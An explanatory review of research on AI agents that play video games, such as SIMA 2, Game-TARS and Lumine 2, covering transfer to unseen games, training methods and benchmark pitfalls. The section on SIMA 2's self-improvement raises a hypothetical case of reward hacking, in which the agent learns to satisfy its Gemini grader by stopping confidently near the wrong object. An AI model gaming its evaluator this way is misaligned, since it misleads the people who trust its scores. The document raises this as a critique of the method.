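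Starting from Gemini let SIMA 2 use more kinds of cue. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although the gameplay instructions it was trained on were all in English. It also interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. These are chosen examples without success rates, so they show that such cues can work but not how often.

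Unlike the agents in the verb-object experiments, Gemini associated ripe tomatoes with red before it was trained on any gameplay. It had to learn from the gameplay how to get to the house.

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people had experience with each game and faced the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. People did better when the team removed the limits. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at interacting with things and managing objects, and was further behind in combat and gathering resources.

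### ASKA and MineDojo

The team tested SIMA 2 in two games kept out of its training, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village and assigns work to its inhabitants. In Minecraft, the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters in a world made of blocks. The team used 50 Minecraft tasks from a set called MineDojo and ran each from 15 different starting conditions.

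Neither game appeared in the gameplay training, but Gemini's own training data may have included text about them. The internet has a great deal of text about Minecraft, and the team chose MineDojo partly to find out how much that knowledge would help an agent that had never played. ASKA only became available in June 2024, so Gemini's data probably contained much less about it. This difference makes the pair a sensible choice, but both games overlap with the training games. Gathering wood, crafting tools and fighting are also central to Valheim, which SIMA 2 had trained on.

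SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In MineDojo, SIMA 1 succeeded at only two of the 50 kinds of task (digging up dirt and fighting a spider). SIMA 2 succeeded at 26, including collecting coal and fighting zombies and skeletons. These figures count kinds of task, so an agent could succeed at 26 and still fail most of its attempts.

In the campfire task, SIMA 1 had trouble applying what it had learned about campfires in other games to ASKA's different graphics. Given the same instruction, SIMA 2 searched until it found a campfire. SIMA 2 could also find the right button in an unfamiliar menu by reading the labels.

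Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap between SIMA 1's poor results here and the 90% its zero-shot versions achieved in 2024. The 2024 score was relative to specialists whose own performance was modest, on tasks that included a lot of basic movement. By 2025 the team had written many more tasks and made the scoring stricter, for example by requiring a success message to stay on the screen for several seconds. Some tasks also required the agent to stop once it had finished. The team suspects that Minecraft's blocky appearance and the specialised knowledge it requires added to SIMA 1's difficulties.

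For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or MineDojo, and gave them written instructions on the basic rules and controls. On their first attempts, the players completed about 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA and about 19% of 16 tasks in MineDojo. The team used only first attempts in the comparison because people learned so quickly that they were no longer really beginners after two or three tasks.

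The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game, but it warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often failed by running out of time, while agents more often failed by exploring badly. The human figures also cover only a subset of the tasks, and with 16 tasks, each one accounts for about six percentage points.

SIMA 2 performs close to a beginner in these tests but still fails most of the time. The human scores are much lower than the 71% that experienced players achieved on the training games, although the tasks were different. The more important gap may be that a person will do much better in their second hour of ASKA than in their first, whereas SIMA 2 has a short memory and its weights don't change while it plays.

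### How much did the game training contribute?

SIMA 2 had a different base model, additional data, one more training game and a stage of reinforcement learning, so its improvement over SIMA 1 doesn't show how much training on games contributed.

The team also tested Gemini models without the game training in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts to get actions in the right format. Training on text and pictures of games had not taught either model to play with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 is a fine-tuned Flash-Lite, so the fine-tuning made a very large difference in those games.

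Judging transfer requires the same comparison in ASKA and MineDojo, but the team reports the untrained models' scores only for the training environments. Those scores were so low that the models would very likely have done badly in the new games too. So some of SIMA 2's success there almost certainly came from its game training. That training may have taught the agent skills such as finding and harvesting resources, or it may mainly have taught it to steer a character and write valid actions, so that it could use Gemini's existing knowledge to complete the tasks.

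SIMA 1's experiments came closer to answering this because they varied only the training games. A similar experiment with SIMA 2 could train separate agents on one, three and all ten games, then test each in ASKA. If the agent trained on one game did nearly as well as the others, the benefit would come mostly from learning the controls.

A later Minecraft result shows how much the controls matter. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents controlled their characters by writing code for Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots, so they didn't need to aim a camera with a mouse. The task was much longer than any in MineDojo, and the models had no special training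 for Minecraft. They were also newer and stronger than the 2025 Gemini models, so the interface isn't the only difference. Still, a model can evidently know how to finish Minecraft without being able to play it the way people do.

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, made a similar point about SIMA 2 in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, calling real-time play from images alone "hard mode". The 3.2% and 7.0% also come from tests of 2025 models. Aggarwal and Welleck argued in 2026 that computer-use agents can already handle many embodied tasks, so there may be less need for game training now.

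### The Gunk and the worlds of Genie 3

ASKA and Minecraft are open-world games about gathering and building, like most of the games in the training set. The team therefore tried SIMA 2 in two less familiar settings, The Gunk and worlds generated by Genie 3. It didn't measure success rates in The Gunk or, at first, in the Genie 3 worlds.

The Gunk is a story-driven game in which the player cleans slime off a planet with a handheld suction device. No training game had such a device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, climbing ledges, jumping over gaps and clearing two areas of slime. It inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the left mouse button to use the device.

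Those words are hints, but every player gets them, so using them is fair. Reading such hints is also one way that game skill could help on a web page, where users follow labels and prompts.

A person gave SIMA 2 instructions throughout this session, so the test shows that the agent could carry out unfamiliar steps when told to, but not that it could have worked out what to do next. The team stopped at a checkpoint called "Campsite" but thinks the agent could probably have gone further.

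Genie 3 is a model that generates a 3D world from a text description or an image and updates it in real time as the player presses keys. The team used it to make photorealistic streets and landscapes. These scenes were newly generated, so they couldn't have been in SIMA 2's training data, and they looked quite different from the games. SIMA 2 found its way to particular places and objects in many of them.

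That is good evidence that the agent's ability to navigate doesn't depend on video-game graphics. But the tasks were mostly about navigation and avoided much of what makes a new commercial game difficult, such as unfamiliar menus and crafting rules. The SIMA 2 results all come from Genie 3. Google DeepMind has since released a successor, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi introduced in *Genie 4* (2026).

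### Learning in a new game without human players

SIMA 2 often failed in new games, so the team also tested whether it could improve by practising. Collecting human recordings for every new game would be slow and expensive. In their place, the team used other Gemini models to set tasks and mark the results:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current scene and proposes something the agent could probably do, such as picking up some sticks.
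2. SIMA 2 tries to do it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100. The score reflects whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted time on unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on these scored attempts, and the new version repeats the process.

The task-setting model can also identify the agent's weak skills and concentrate on those. For example, ASKA's crafting menu was quite different from the menus SIMA 2 had trained on. The agent struggled with it at first but learned to use it after the task-setting model assigned more practice.

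To measure the improvement, the team skipped the first step and gave the agent a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, including gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks at the start and on all of them after several rounds. By then, its average score was higher than that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

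The zero-shot test measured how well the agent's skills carry over to a new game. These scores instead show how well it can learn one, because by the end it had trained in ASKA on the same tasks. Earlier training still made this learning possible by giving the agent some early successes to learn from, which OpenAI's agents had lacked on some web tasks in Universe.

The Genie 3 experiment is a better test of transfer. SIMA 2 practised only in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes, with tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. However, both kinds of scene came from the same world generator, and the tasks mostly involved finding something and walking to it.

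The weakness in both experiments is that Gemini supplied the training scores and the scores that measured improvement. If Gemini tended to give high marks when the agent stopped confidently in front of an object, even the wrong one, training would teach SIMA 2 to do that, and its measured performance would rise whether or not it got better at the task. The team adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but used a small set of examples recorded before this training could exploit any scoring mistakes.

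The comparison with experienced players has the same problem, since Gemini scored the players too. Gemini also deducted points for unnecessary actions, so a player who looked around before completing the task could have lost points that an agent trained repeatedly on that task would not.

One result in ASKA depends less on Gemini's judgement. After practising with tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent started a new game and a person told it which steps to take. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It is easy to check whether a shelter has been built, so this supports the view that the agent had really learned something. The team could strengthen the case by running the improved agent through the original ASKA test, which used on-screen text to detect success.

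### What the training cost

Training a model on narrow data can damage abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This matters for web forms because an agent may need to reason about dates, prices or conditions as well as find the right box. The team tested SIMA 2 on programming problems, competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and compared its scores with those of Gemini without the game training.

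| Test | Change after fine-tuning | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These changes are relative, so a model that scored 60 in mathematics before the game training would score about 51 after all of it. Reinforcement learning restored some of the mathematical ability that fine-tuning had removed, but the loss in programming roughly doubled.

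*SIMA 2* describes the losses as minor. They are small compared with those of some robot models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on actions. But a fall of nearly a fifth in science is substantial, especially since the team had mixed in ordinary training data to prevent this. The tests also don't involve clicking or screen reading, so they can't show whether the agent became better or worse at using software, which could have improved even if its reasoning declined.

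One way to work around the loss is to leave difficult reasoning to another model. In some demonstrations, the team gave Gemini Pro the recent video and had it periodically send SIMA 2 a new instruction. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram. They also followed a user's opening instruction to do the opposite of everything that came after, so "Go right" made the character go left. SIMA 2 on its own depends more on the latest instruction. Using two models keeps the larger one's abilities intact, but success then depends on both, and it is harder to tell how much the game-trained model contributed.

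### No web pages, and no newer scores

The SIMA 2 paper contains no tests on web pages, forms or CAPTCHAs. The closest tests are of menu use, which the team counts as a separate skill, with tasks such as opening an inventory or clicking on a named item. Abi Raad and colleagues had already noted that game menus resemble the interfaces in computer-control benchmarks. This resemblance makes transfer plausible, and SIMA 2's success with unfamiliar menus in ASKA makes it slightly more plausible. But the difference between relative and absolute pointing is still a practical obstacle.

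The missing experiment would compare three models on the same web forms: SIMA 2, the original Flash-Lite, and a version of Flash-Lite fine-tuned for as long on something else. The original Flash-Lite would probably score much higher on forms than the 3.2% it scored in games, so SIMA 2's training could raise that score by less and lower it by more.

DeepMind's plans for SIMA 2 involve robots and games. The announcement of *SIMA 2* describes navigation and tool use as building blocks for physical assistants. The team says the agent's main weaknesses are a short memory and difficulty with long tasks, precise control and understanding complicated 3D scenes. SIMA 2 was available only to a small group of academics and game developers, so outsiders have had little chance to run the missing comparisons.

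SIMA 2 was still the current version in August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described DeepMind's work with game studios. It gives no new scores on held-out games. Its main news is a partnership around EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one universe. The research starts in an offline copy. DeepMind wants to use the game to study memory, planning over weeks or months, and learning new skills without forgetting old ones.

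## Tests of an agent trained on hundreds of games: Game-TARS

SIMA 2 learned to play from ten large environments, while for Game-TARS, released in October 2025, ByteDance Seed collected recordings from more than 500 games, including racing games, shooters and role-playing games. The first stage of Game-TARS's training used about 20,000 hours of play from roughly 100 games, mixed with image captions, questions about pictures and other general material. The second stage used about 2,000 hours from roughly 500 games to teach the agent to follow a prompt.

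Controls differ widely across 500 games. One game uses the space bar to jump and another uses the up arrow, and mouse sensitivity varies too. Much of the design is therefore meant to make the agent work out the controls from the prompt or its own recent play.

### Three actions for every game

Game-TARS has three actions, besides the option of doing nothing:

- move the mouse by a given distance, horizontally and vertically
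- click the left or right mouse button
- press one or more keys

None of these mentions jumping, crafting or steering. The prompt explains what each key does in the current game, so the agent's choice depends on three things:

$$a_t \sim P(\cdot \mid I, A, o_t)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $A$ is the list of available actions with their meanings, and $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$.

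ByteDance found that with little training data, the absolute pointing used for ordinary software worked better than the three basic actions. The basic actions came close only after large-scale training, but they made it possible to combine recordings from very different games in one training set.

### Shuffling the keys

After the first stage, the agent had strong habits. It might press the space bar to jump even when the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow, and it often pressed W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever was on the screen.

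To fix this, ByteDance changed the keys in the recordings. In one training example, every W becomes an X, and the prompt defines X as "move forward". In another, a different key means "move forward". An agent that always presses W will usually be wrong, so it has to use the list of keys in the prompt.

Some controls are hard to describe in words, such as a special attack that differs between characters. For these, ByteDance added short clips of an action and its effect to the prompt. It sometimes removed the written descriptions so that the agent had to infer the controls from the clips. In another exercise, the agent saw the frames before and after an action and had to identify the action.

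Shuffling the keys forces the agent to use $A$, the list of controls, but does much less to make it use $I$, the instruction. An agent could learn that X means forward and still walk forward when told to stay put. ByteDance used a separate method to train the agent to follow instructions, adding a written task to each recording in the second stage.

### Calibrating the mouse

The random scaling of mouse movements works much like the shuffling of keys. With a factor of 2, a recorded movement of 30 units becomes 60, but the camera in the recording still turns by the same amount.

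At the start of a segment, the agent has no earlier movements from which to infer the factor. To avoid penalising the agent for failing to guess a random number, ByteDance left its first few movements out of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It also made each segment at least 80 frames long, to give the agent enough history to infer the factor from.

An agent trained this way should need a few movements in a new game before it can aim accurately, much like a person using an unfamiliar mouse.

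### Discounting repeated actions

Players hold keys down for long stretches, which causes a problem for imitation learning. In a recording where someone walks forward for several seconds, an agent can predict nearly every action by copying the previous one. But it will do badly at the moments that matter, when the player stops, turns or jumps.

ByteDance therefore gave repeated actions less weight in the loss:

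$$\text{weight} = \gamma^{\,k-1}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times in a row the action has occurred. Suppose a player holds W for five steps and then presses the space bar.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | W | W | W | W | W | Space |
| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1 |

The five steps of walking together weigh 31/16, or about 1.94, instead of 5, so the jump's share of the total weight rises from 17% to 34%. However long the player holds W, the combined weight of the walking steps stays below 2.

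ByteDance compared agents trained with and without this discount on 1,000 recordings. The agent without it predicted 59% of all actions correctly, but only 12% when it predicted a change of action. With the discount, the figures were 47% and 39%. The agent with the discount did better in live play, despite its lower overall accuracy. Success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2% with the discount, but success in tasks that involved exploring and handling objects rose by only about one point.

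### Reasoning at selected steps

Game-TARS can write a short thought before it acts. To teach it when to think, ByteDance first had it predict recorded actions without reasoning, and marked the steps it got wrong. At those steps the agent generated candidate thoughts, and ByteDance kept only those that led to the action the human had taken.

| | No reasoning | Reasoning at every step | Reasoning at selected steps |
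|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game, time to first checkpoint (lower is better) | 12.4 s | 11.3 s | 9.3 s |
| Doom, average reward | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 2048, a number puzzle, points | 445 | 986 | 924 |
| Average tokens (pieces of text) per step | 22 | 68 | 37 |

Reasoning greatly improved the agent's performance in the puzzle but lowered it in Doom, a fast shooter. A main cause of the drop was that the agent sometimes wrongly concluded it had already reached a goal and stopped acting.

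### Four browser games, Doom and MiniWorld

ByteDance ran the zero-shot tests on four 3D games from Poki, a browser game website. It compared Game-TARS-mini, a small version of the agent, with GPT-5 and with people who had never played the games. The prompts gave different amounts of help.

| Game | Measure | Keys | Help besides the key list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Time to the first checkpoint | 4 | Tutorial |
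| Temple Run | Score after 20 seconds | 4 | Tutorial and hint |
| Jump Only | Levels completed in 20 seconds | 2 | Tutorial and hint |
| Airplane Flying | Score before crashing | 2 | None |

Game-TARS came close to the human scores or beat them in most of the games. It beat the new players in Jump Only and Airplane Flying, the two games with only two keys, but with just four games that may be a coincidence. None of the four uses the mouse, so these results don't test whether the mouse calibration works in a new game.

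ByteDance also tested the agent in two research environments. In ViZDoom, which is based on Doom, it scored higher than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps. Game-TARS had trained on other shooters but not on Doom. ByteDance reports that it peeked round corners and dodged projectiles. In MiniWorld, a set of plain 3D rooms for testing navigation, it did well on nearly every map.

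In Minecraft, Game-TARS-mini completed 72% of tasks that involved exploring or handling objects, and 66% of combat tasks. It had trained on a large amount of Minecraft, so these were new tasks in a familiar game. SIMA 2, by contrast, had never played Minecraft before its test.

### What the text contributed

The prompt for Race includes "Hold down arrowup to maintain high speed" and instructions on when to steer and what to avoid hitting. The hint for Temple Run is that a red arrow will appear on the screen at the start to show which key to press. An agent that does well with this prompt has used brief instructions on how to play, and perhaps also what its base model had learned about Temple Run, a famous game.

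ByteDance didn't test the agent without the tutorials or hints, so their effect is unknown. In Airplane Flying, the agent beat new players with two keys and a one-line instruction, so a tutorial isn't always necessary. That result doesn't show what the tutorials added in the other three games, because their rules are different.

The instructions are a weak test of whether the agent follows language, because any player would do things like "Play the temple run game" and "Avoid the obstacle ahead" without being told. Similarly, in the room with one object, an agent can lift the right thing without reading the word. A proper test needs two different goals in the same scene, such as collecting the coins in one run and avoiding them in the next.

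### Best runs and a stopped clock

ByteDance ran the agents at least five times in each browser game and reported the best run. It recruited at least four new players for each game and reported their best scores too. Choosing the best run on both sides is fairer than doing so on one, but it hides how reliable the agent is. If an agent clears a level with probability $p$ in one run, the chance that it does so at least once in five is

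$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is 67%. An agent that usually fails can therefore look like one that usually succeeds.

A later paper, *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It reports the mean, worst and best runs for each of 31 browser-game tasks. Its baseline agent scored 25.0% on average, but would have scored 32.2% if only the best run of each task counted and 18.3% if only the worst did.

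The agent also has an advantage because the clock pauses while it computes. In Jump Only, a person has 20 seconds to see, decide and press. At one decision every 50 to 100 milliseconds, the agent would make 200 to 400 decisions in 20 seconds of game time. If each took a second to compute, the run would last between three and seven minutes in real time.

ByteDance built Game-TARS-mini from its own vision-language model, Seed-VL-1.5, but didn't report how Seed-VL-1.5 does in the browser games without the game training. That comparison would best show transfer, and a comparison with GPT-5 can't replace it because GPT-5 is a separate model. ByteDance varied the training data in one experiment, but measured the effect in Minecraft rather than in the browser games.

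These tests don't support the claim about web pages either, because the prompts for all four games allow only a few keys, and the agent never clicks or types text.

### GameWorld

ByteDance chose four games and scored the results itself. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) offered a broader test, with 34 browser games and 170 tasks. Most of the games are 2D, such as Pac-Man, Tetris and Minesweeper, but a few are 3D, including a Minecraft clone and Wolfenstein 3D, an early shooter. Game-TARS wasn't among the agents tested.

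A program reads the score directly from the game's internal state, so no judge has to interpret a video. Each task has a target, and an agent that falls short gets partial credit:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{best score reached} - \text{starting score}}{\text{target score} - \text{starting score}}$$

If the task is to collect 20 coins and the agent collects 8, its progress is 40% and the task counts as a failure. An agent that dies can start again, but all its attempts together must fit within 100 actions. As in ByteDance's browser tests, the game pauses while the model computes.

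Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models using two interfaces. Some models acted as computer-use agents and chose keys and screen positions. Others picked named moves such as "look left", which a program turned into key presses. Five models used both interfaces, for a total of 18 pairs of model and interface.

| Player | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, named moves) | 21.2% | 41.9% |
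| Best computer-use agent (Seed-1.8) | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Human novice | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Human expert | 77.1% | 82.6% |

The best agent scored far below even the novice, but each human row shows only one person's results. Both people were computer science postgraduates, and the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls beforehand. Another novice might well have scored ten points higher or lower, but probably not 34 points lower.

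The two interfaces produced almost the same results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.4% of tasks with raw keys and mouse actions and 20.6% with named moves, and Seed-1.8 completed 20.0% with each. In repeated runs of two other models, the success rate varied by about one point, so these differences are too small to mean much. The similarity is surprising because models without game training could hardly play in the SIMA 2 work. In these simpler games, choosing the right key was apparently not the main difficulty.

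Agents did best in puzzles with clear rules and in games that reward quick reactions, where the pause gave them all the time they needed. They did badly at simple timing, such as dropping a block at the right moment, and at the open-ended simulation games. In the simulation games, the best agent completed 15% of the tasks, while the novice completed 60%.

All the agents received the game's rules and controls along with the task. Like ByteDance's tests, GameWorld therefore can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the explanation.

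### Seven months later

The April scores are now badly out of date. *AutoPILOT* (November 2026) reports that, with the clock paused, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 84.1% of the GameWorld tasks using a harness called VISTA and 82.9% using one called AutoPILOT. Both figures are above the human expert's 77.1%.

However, the expert was limited to 100 actions per task, and only 66% of AutoPILOT's successes took 100 steps or fewer. If that share applies to GPT-6.1 Sol and one step is comparable to one human action, its success rate within the original limit would be about 55%, level with the novice's. That would still be more than double the best score in April.

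Pausing the game helped some agents much more than others. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.1% of tasks with pausing and 41.2% without it. With AutoPILOT, which is designed for real-time play, it completed 72.4% with pausing and 67.6% without it. ByteDance's paused results could therefore slightly or greatly overstate how well Game-TARS would do in a running game, depending on its speed and the program around it.

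*AutoPILOT* also found that random actions, or no actions at all, can complete 34 of the 170 tasks within 60 seconds. That is 20% of the benchmark, close to the best success rate in April. A success rate of around 20% on GameWorld is therefore poor evidence of skill, though random actions or inaction can't explain one of 84%. The finding doesn't show that the April agents were no better than chance, because the time limits were different and the weakest agent completed only 12.4% of the tasks, so agents don't complete these 34 automatically.

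GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model, and these results don't show that training on games produced its score. GameWorld's games are well known, and GPT-6.1 Sol's base model may have learned a lot about them from text. For the claim about 3D worlds, a high score on GameWorld mainly shows that strong models may need less special training to play simple games.

### Other agents in unfamiliar games

*Player-1*, discussed below, lists Game-TARS as not publicly available, so outsiders can't run it on GameWorld or repeat its tests with shorter prompts. Several projects in 2026 trained their own agents and tested them in games left out of some or all of their training.

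*NitroGen* (2026) used even more games than ByteDance did. Its researchers automatically extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos, covering over 1,000 games, and trained a model to imitate them. On games outside the training set, the model's success rates were up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. This comparison measures transfer because those models hadn't trained on the earlier games. But 52% is the best case, and a relative gain of that size could mean a rise from 25% to 38%. The test tasks also didn't involve written instructions, so they show that skill carries over between games, but not that text can direct it.

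*Game2Player* (2026) separates training from testing especially cleanly. Its researchers split their collection by game and kept 50 games, with all 287 of their tasks, out of the training data. They also tested on GameWorld, which shares no games with their collection. The researchers also found that in one card game, a fault in the test environment left the table empty after the player chose a character, so an agent would have failed there however well it played.

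*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* used a similar separation, training its RTC-2B model on 395 small browser games and testing it on GameWorld.

The experiment by Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Player-1* is the most informative because it measures the same model before and after each stage of training. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, and first trained it to imitate 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games. They then used reinforcement learning in 16 small 2D and 3D worlds they had built, with exercises in aiming, fighting, driving, navigation and crafting.

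The researchers constantly varied these worlds' colours, layout, camera position and control sensitivity. Varying the sensitivity resembles ByteDance's random mouse scaling, except that here the agent also experiences the results of its own movements during training. A program awarded points for hits, checkpoints and crafted items, which avoids the weakness in SIMA 2's practice runs, where Gemini judged the attempts.

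They then gave the agent 300 tasks in Minecraft, with eight attempts at each.

| Stage | All tasks | Combat | Gathering resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2% | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| After imitating human play | 10.5% | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| After practice in the 16 worlds | 38.3% | 52.3% | 10.4% |

Minecraft wasn't one of the 16 worlds, so the rise from 10.5% (95% interval 8.7 to 12.5) to 38.3% (35.1 to 41.6) is good evidence of transfer from one set of worlds to another. The human recordings may have included Minecraft, even though the reinforcement learning didn't. But the agents in the last two rows had the same recordings, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

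Nearly all of the gain came in combat. Five of the 16 worlds involved fighting and, judging by the averages, so did about two thirds of the Minecraft tasks. If combat and gathering had counted equally, the final score would have been about 31%. A larger model also improved mostly in combat, rising from 30.3% to 55.6%, compared with 9.5% to 12.0% in gathering. Skill at moving, aiming and striking at the right time probably carried over much more than the ability to find and collect what an instruction names.

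*Player-1* also shows that scores from different test programs, or harnesses, are barely comparable. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a computer-use agent from ByteDance, completed 12.4% of the GameWorld tasks in the original tests but 5.5% in the tests for *Player-1*. The model and the benchmark were the same, and the same researcher led both projects. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey published in September 2026, also finds that results depend on the harness.

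The short practice episodes may help explain the weak results in gathering. Each lasted at most 50 turns, while an attempt in Minecraft could take 1,000 steps. Fifty turns are plenty for learning to hit a moving target, but leave little time to practise searching for something, losing track of it and trying somewhere else.

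## Long playthroughs and what single runs can show

Finishing a large commercial game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than the Minecraft tasks in *Player-1*. Since late 2025, a few agents have completed whole storylines. These playthroughs test abilities that short tasks don't, such as keeping to a goal for hours and recovering from mistakes.

A finished game proves that the agent can finish it, but not how often it would. It also seldom shows what caused the success, because researchers rarely test a differently trained agent on the same game.

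### How much one success can prove

If an agent's true chance of finishing a game is $p$, its chance of finishing $n$ times in $n$ attempts is $p^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the results:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all successful | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible success rate | 5% | 55% | 74% | 86% |

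An agent that finishes on its only attempt might therefore fail 19 times out of 20. Even this estimate assumes the researchers would have published a failure. If they made ten attempts and published only a success, the true success rate could be as low as 0.5%.

Most games also let a player who dies retry from a recent checkpoint, so an agent that wins a certain fight one time in ten has about a 96% chance of getting past it within 30 tries. To finish the story, it only has to avoid getting permanently stuck. Completion time is a better measure of how well it played than whether it finished, because every failed try adds time.

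Large story games usually show the current objective on screen and mark its location. An agent told to complete the main story gets a new short instruction from the game every few minutes, so its success is weaker evidence of planning than one might expect from the length of the run.

### Lumine: one training game and two new ones

ByteDance Seed trained the first Lumine agent in Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy role-playing game. The team started with Qwen2-VL-7B-Base, an open vision-language model, and used 1,731 hours of human play to teach it basic actions, 200 hours to teach it to follow instructions, and 15 hours to teach it to reason in writing when necessary. The agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes.

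*Lumine* also reports on much longer missions, some of them well outside the training data.

| Mission | Usual length for a person | Training data that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, Mondstadt story, Act I | About 1 hour | Recorded play and reasoning examples |
| Genshin Impact, Mondstadt story, Acts II and III | About 4 hours | Recorded play only |
| Genshin Impact, first mission in the region of Liyue | About 1 hour | None |
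| Wuthering Waves, opening missions | About 100 minutes | None, and a different game |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | About 5 hours | None, and a different game |

Lumine completed all of these. It was about as efficient as an expert human player in Act I and did comparably well in Acts II and III, so the reasoning it had learned from 15 hours of examples carried over to missions for which it had no examples. It used that reasoning to summarise what had happened and choose its next goal, whereas SIMA 2 needed a person's instructions throughout its session in The Gunk.

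The last two missions are the best evidence of transfer between worlds, because ByteDance did no further training for them. But both games resemble Genshin Impact in their look and menus, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer. Its combat is turn-based, unlike Genshin Impact's, but that also removes the need for quick reactions.

### Lumine 2: 134 games and a longer memory

Lumine 2 followed in December 2026, from a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the team trained the model on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Its base model is Qwen3.5-9B, which the *Player-1* researchers also used.

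Like its predecessor, Lumine 2 sees only the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse. It receives five screenshots a second and returns one action for each. Unlike in Game-TARS's browser tests, the game doesn't pause. The agent shares a single consumer graphics card with the game and takes an average of 136 milliseconds per step, within the 200 available for each, according to Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), which summarises the documentation released with the model.

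At that pace, a 24-hour playthrough produces over 400,000 screenshots, far too many for the model to keep. Lumine 2 therefore has a memory with two timescales:

- The recent history holds up to 120 frames, or 24 seconds of play. This is long enough to keep track of an enemy that has just moved out of view.
- The episodic history holds up to 15 earlier stretches of the agent's own reasoning, reaching back several minutes. The agent reasons only when it judges that a situation needs it, so these tend to come from moments of decision.

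Lumine 2 was the first agent to complete the main storylines of modern big-budget games. It finished Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game set in a futuristic city, in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also took a new World of Warcraft character to level 31 in 21 hours.

*Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average player needs roughly 27.3 hours to finish the game. People's times probably include some wandering and side jobs, so Lumine 2's shorter time doesn't show that it plays better than the average person. It does rule out that the agent got through mostly by dying and trying again, since that would have taken much longer.

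Completion times also depend on the starting point. Lumine 2 started from a fresh account and took 14.3 hours to complete the Mondstadt story, which normally takes five hours. Genshin Impact requires new players to gain levels before it unlocks the later chapters, so the two figures probably don't cover the same work.

### An unseen expansion and unseen games

Lumine 2 also completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion to Cyberpunk 2077 that the team had left out of its training. The agent can't have memorised the route through those missions from recordings. This is strong evidence that it can handle new characters, places and objectives. But the expansion keeps the original game's controls, combat and menus, so it is closer to a new task in a familiar game than to a new environment.

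The team tested Lumine 2 in 35 games, 14 of them absent from its training. One of the unseen games, Honkai: Star Rail, resembles Genshin Impact and has been popular for years, so the base model was probably trained on a lot of text about it. Another, Phantom Blade Zero, is a much newer action game, so text about it can't have helped nearly as much.

Lumine 2 made hours of meaningful progress in the unseen games. That could mean that it reached a point people reach after several hours, or that it kept advancing for several hours at its own speed, even if it took three hours to get through 20 minutes' worth of story. Local Model Watch found no benchmark scores in the documentation that would show which meaning is correct. A count of the missions completed in each game, alongside the time a new player needs for them, would be easier to interpret.

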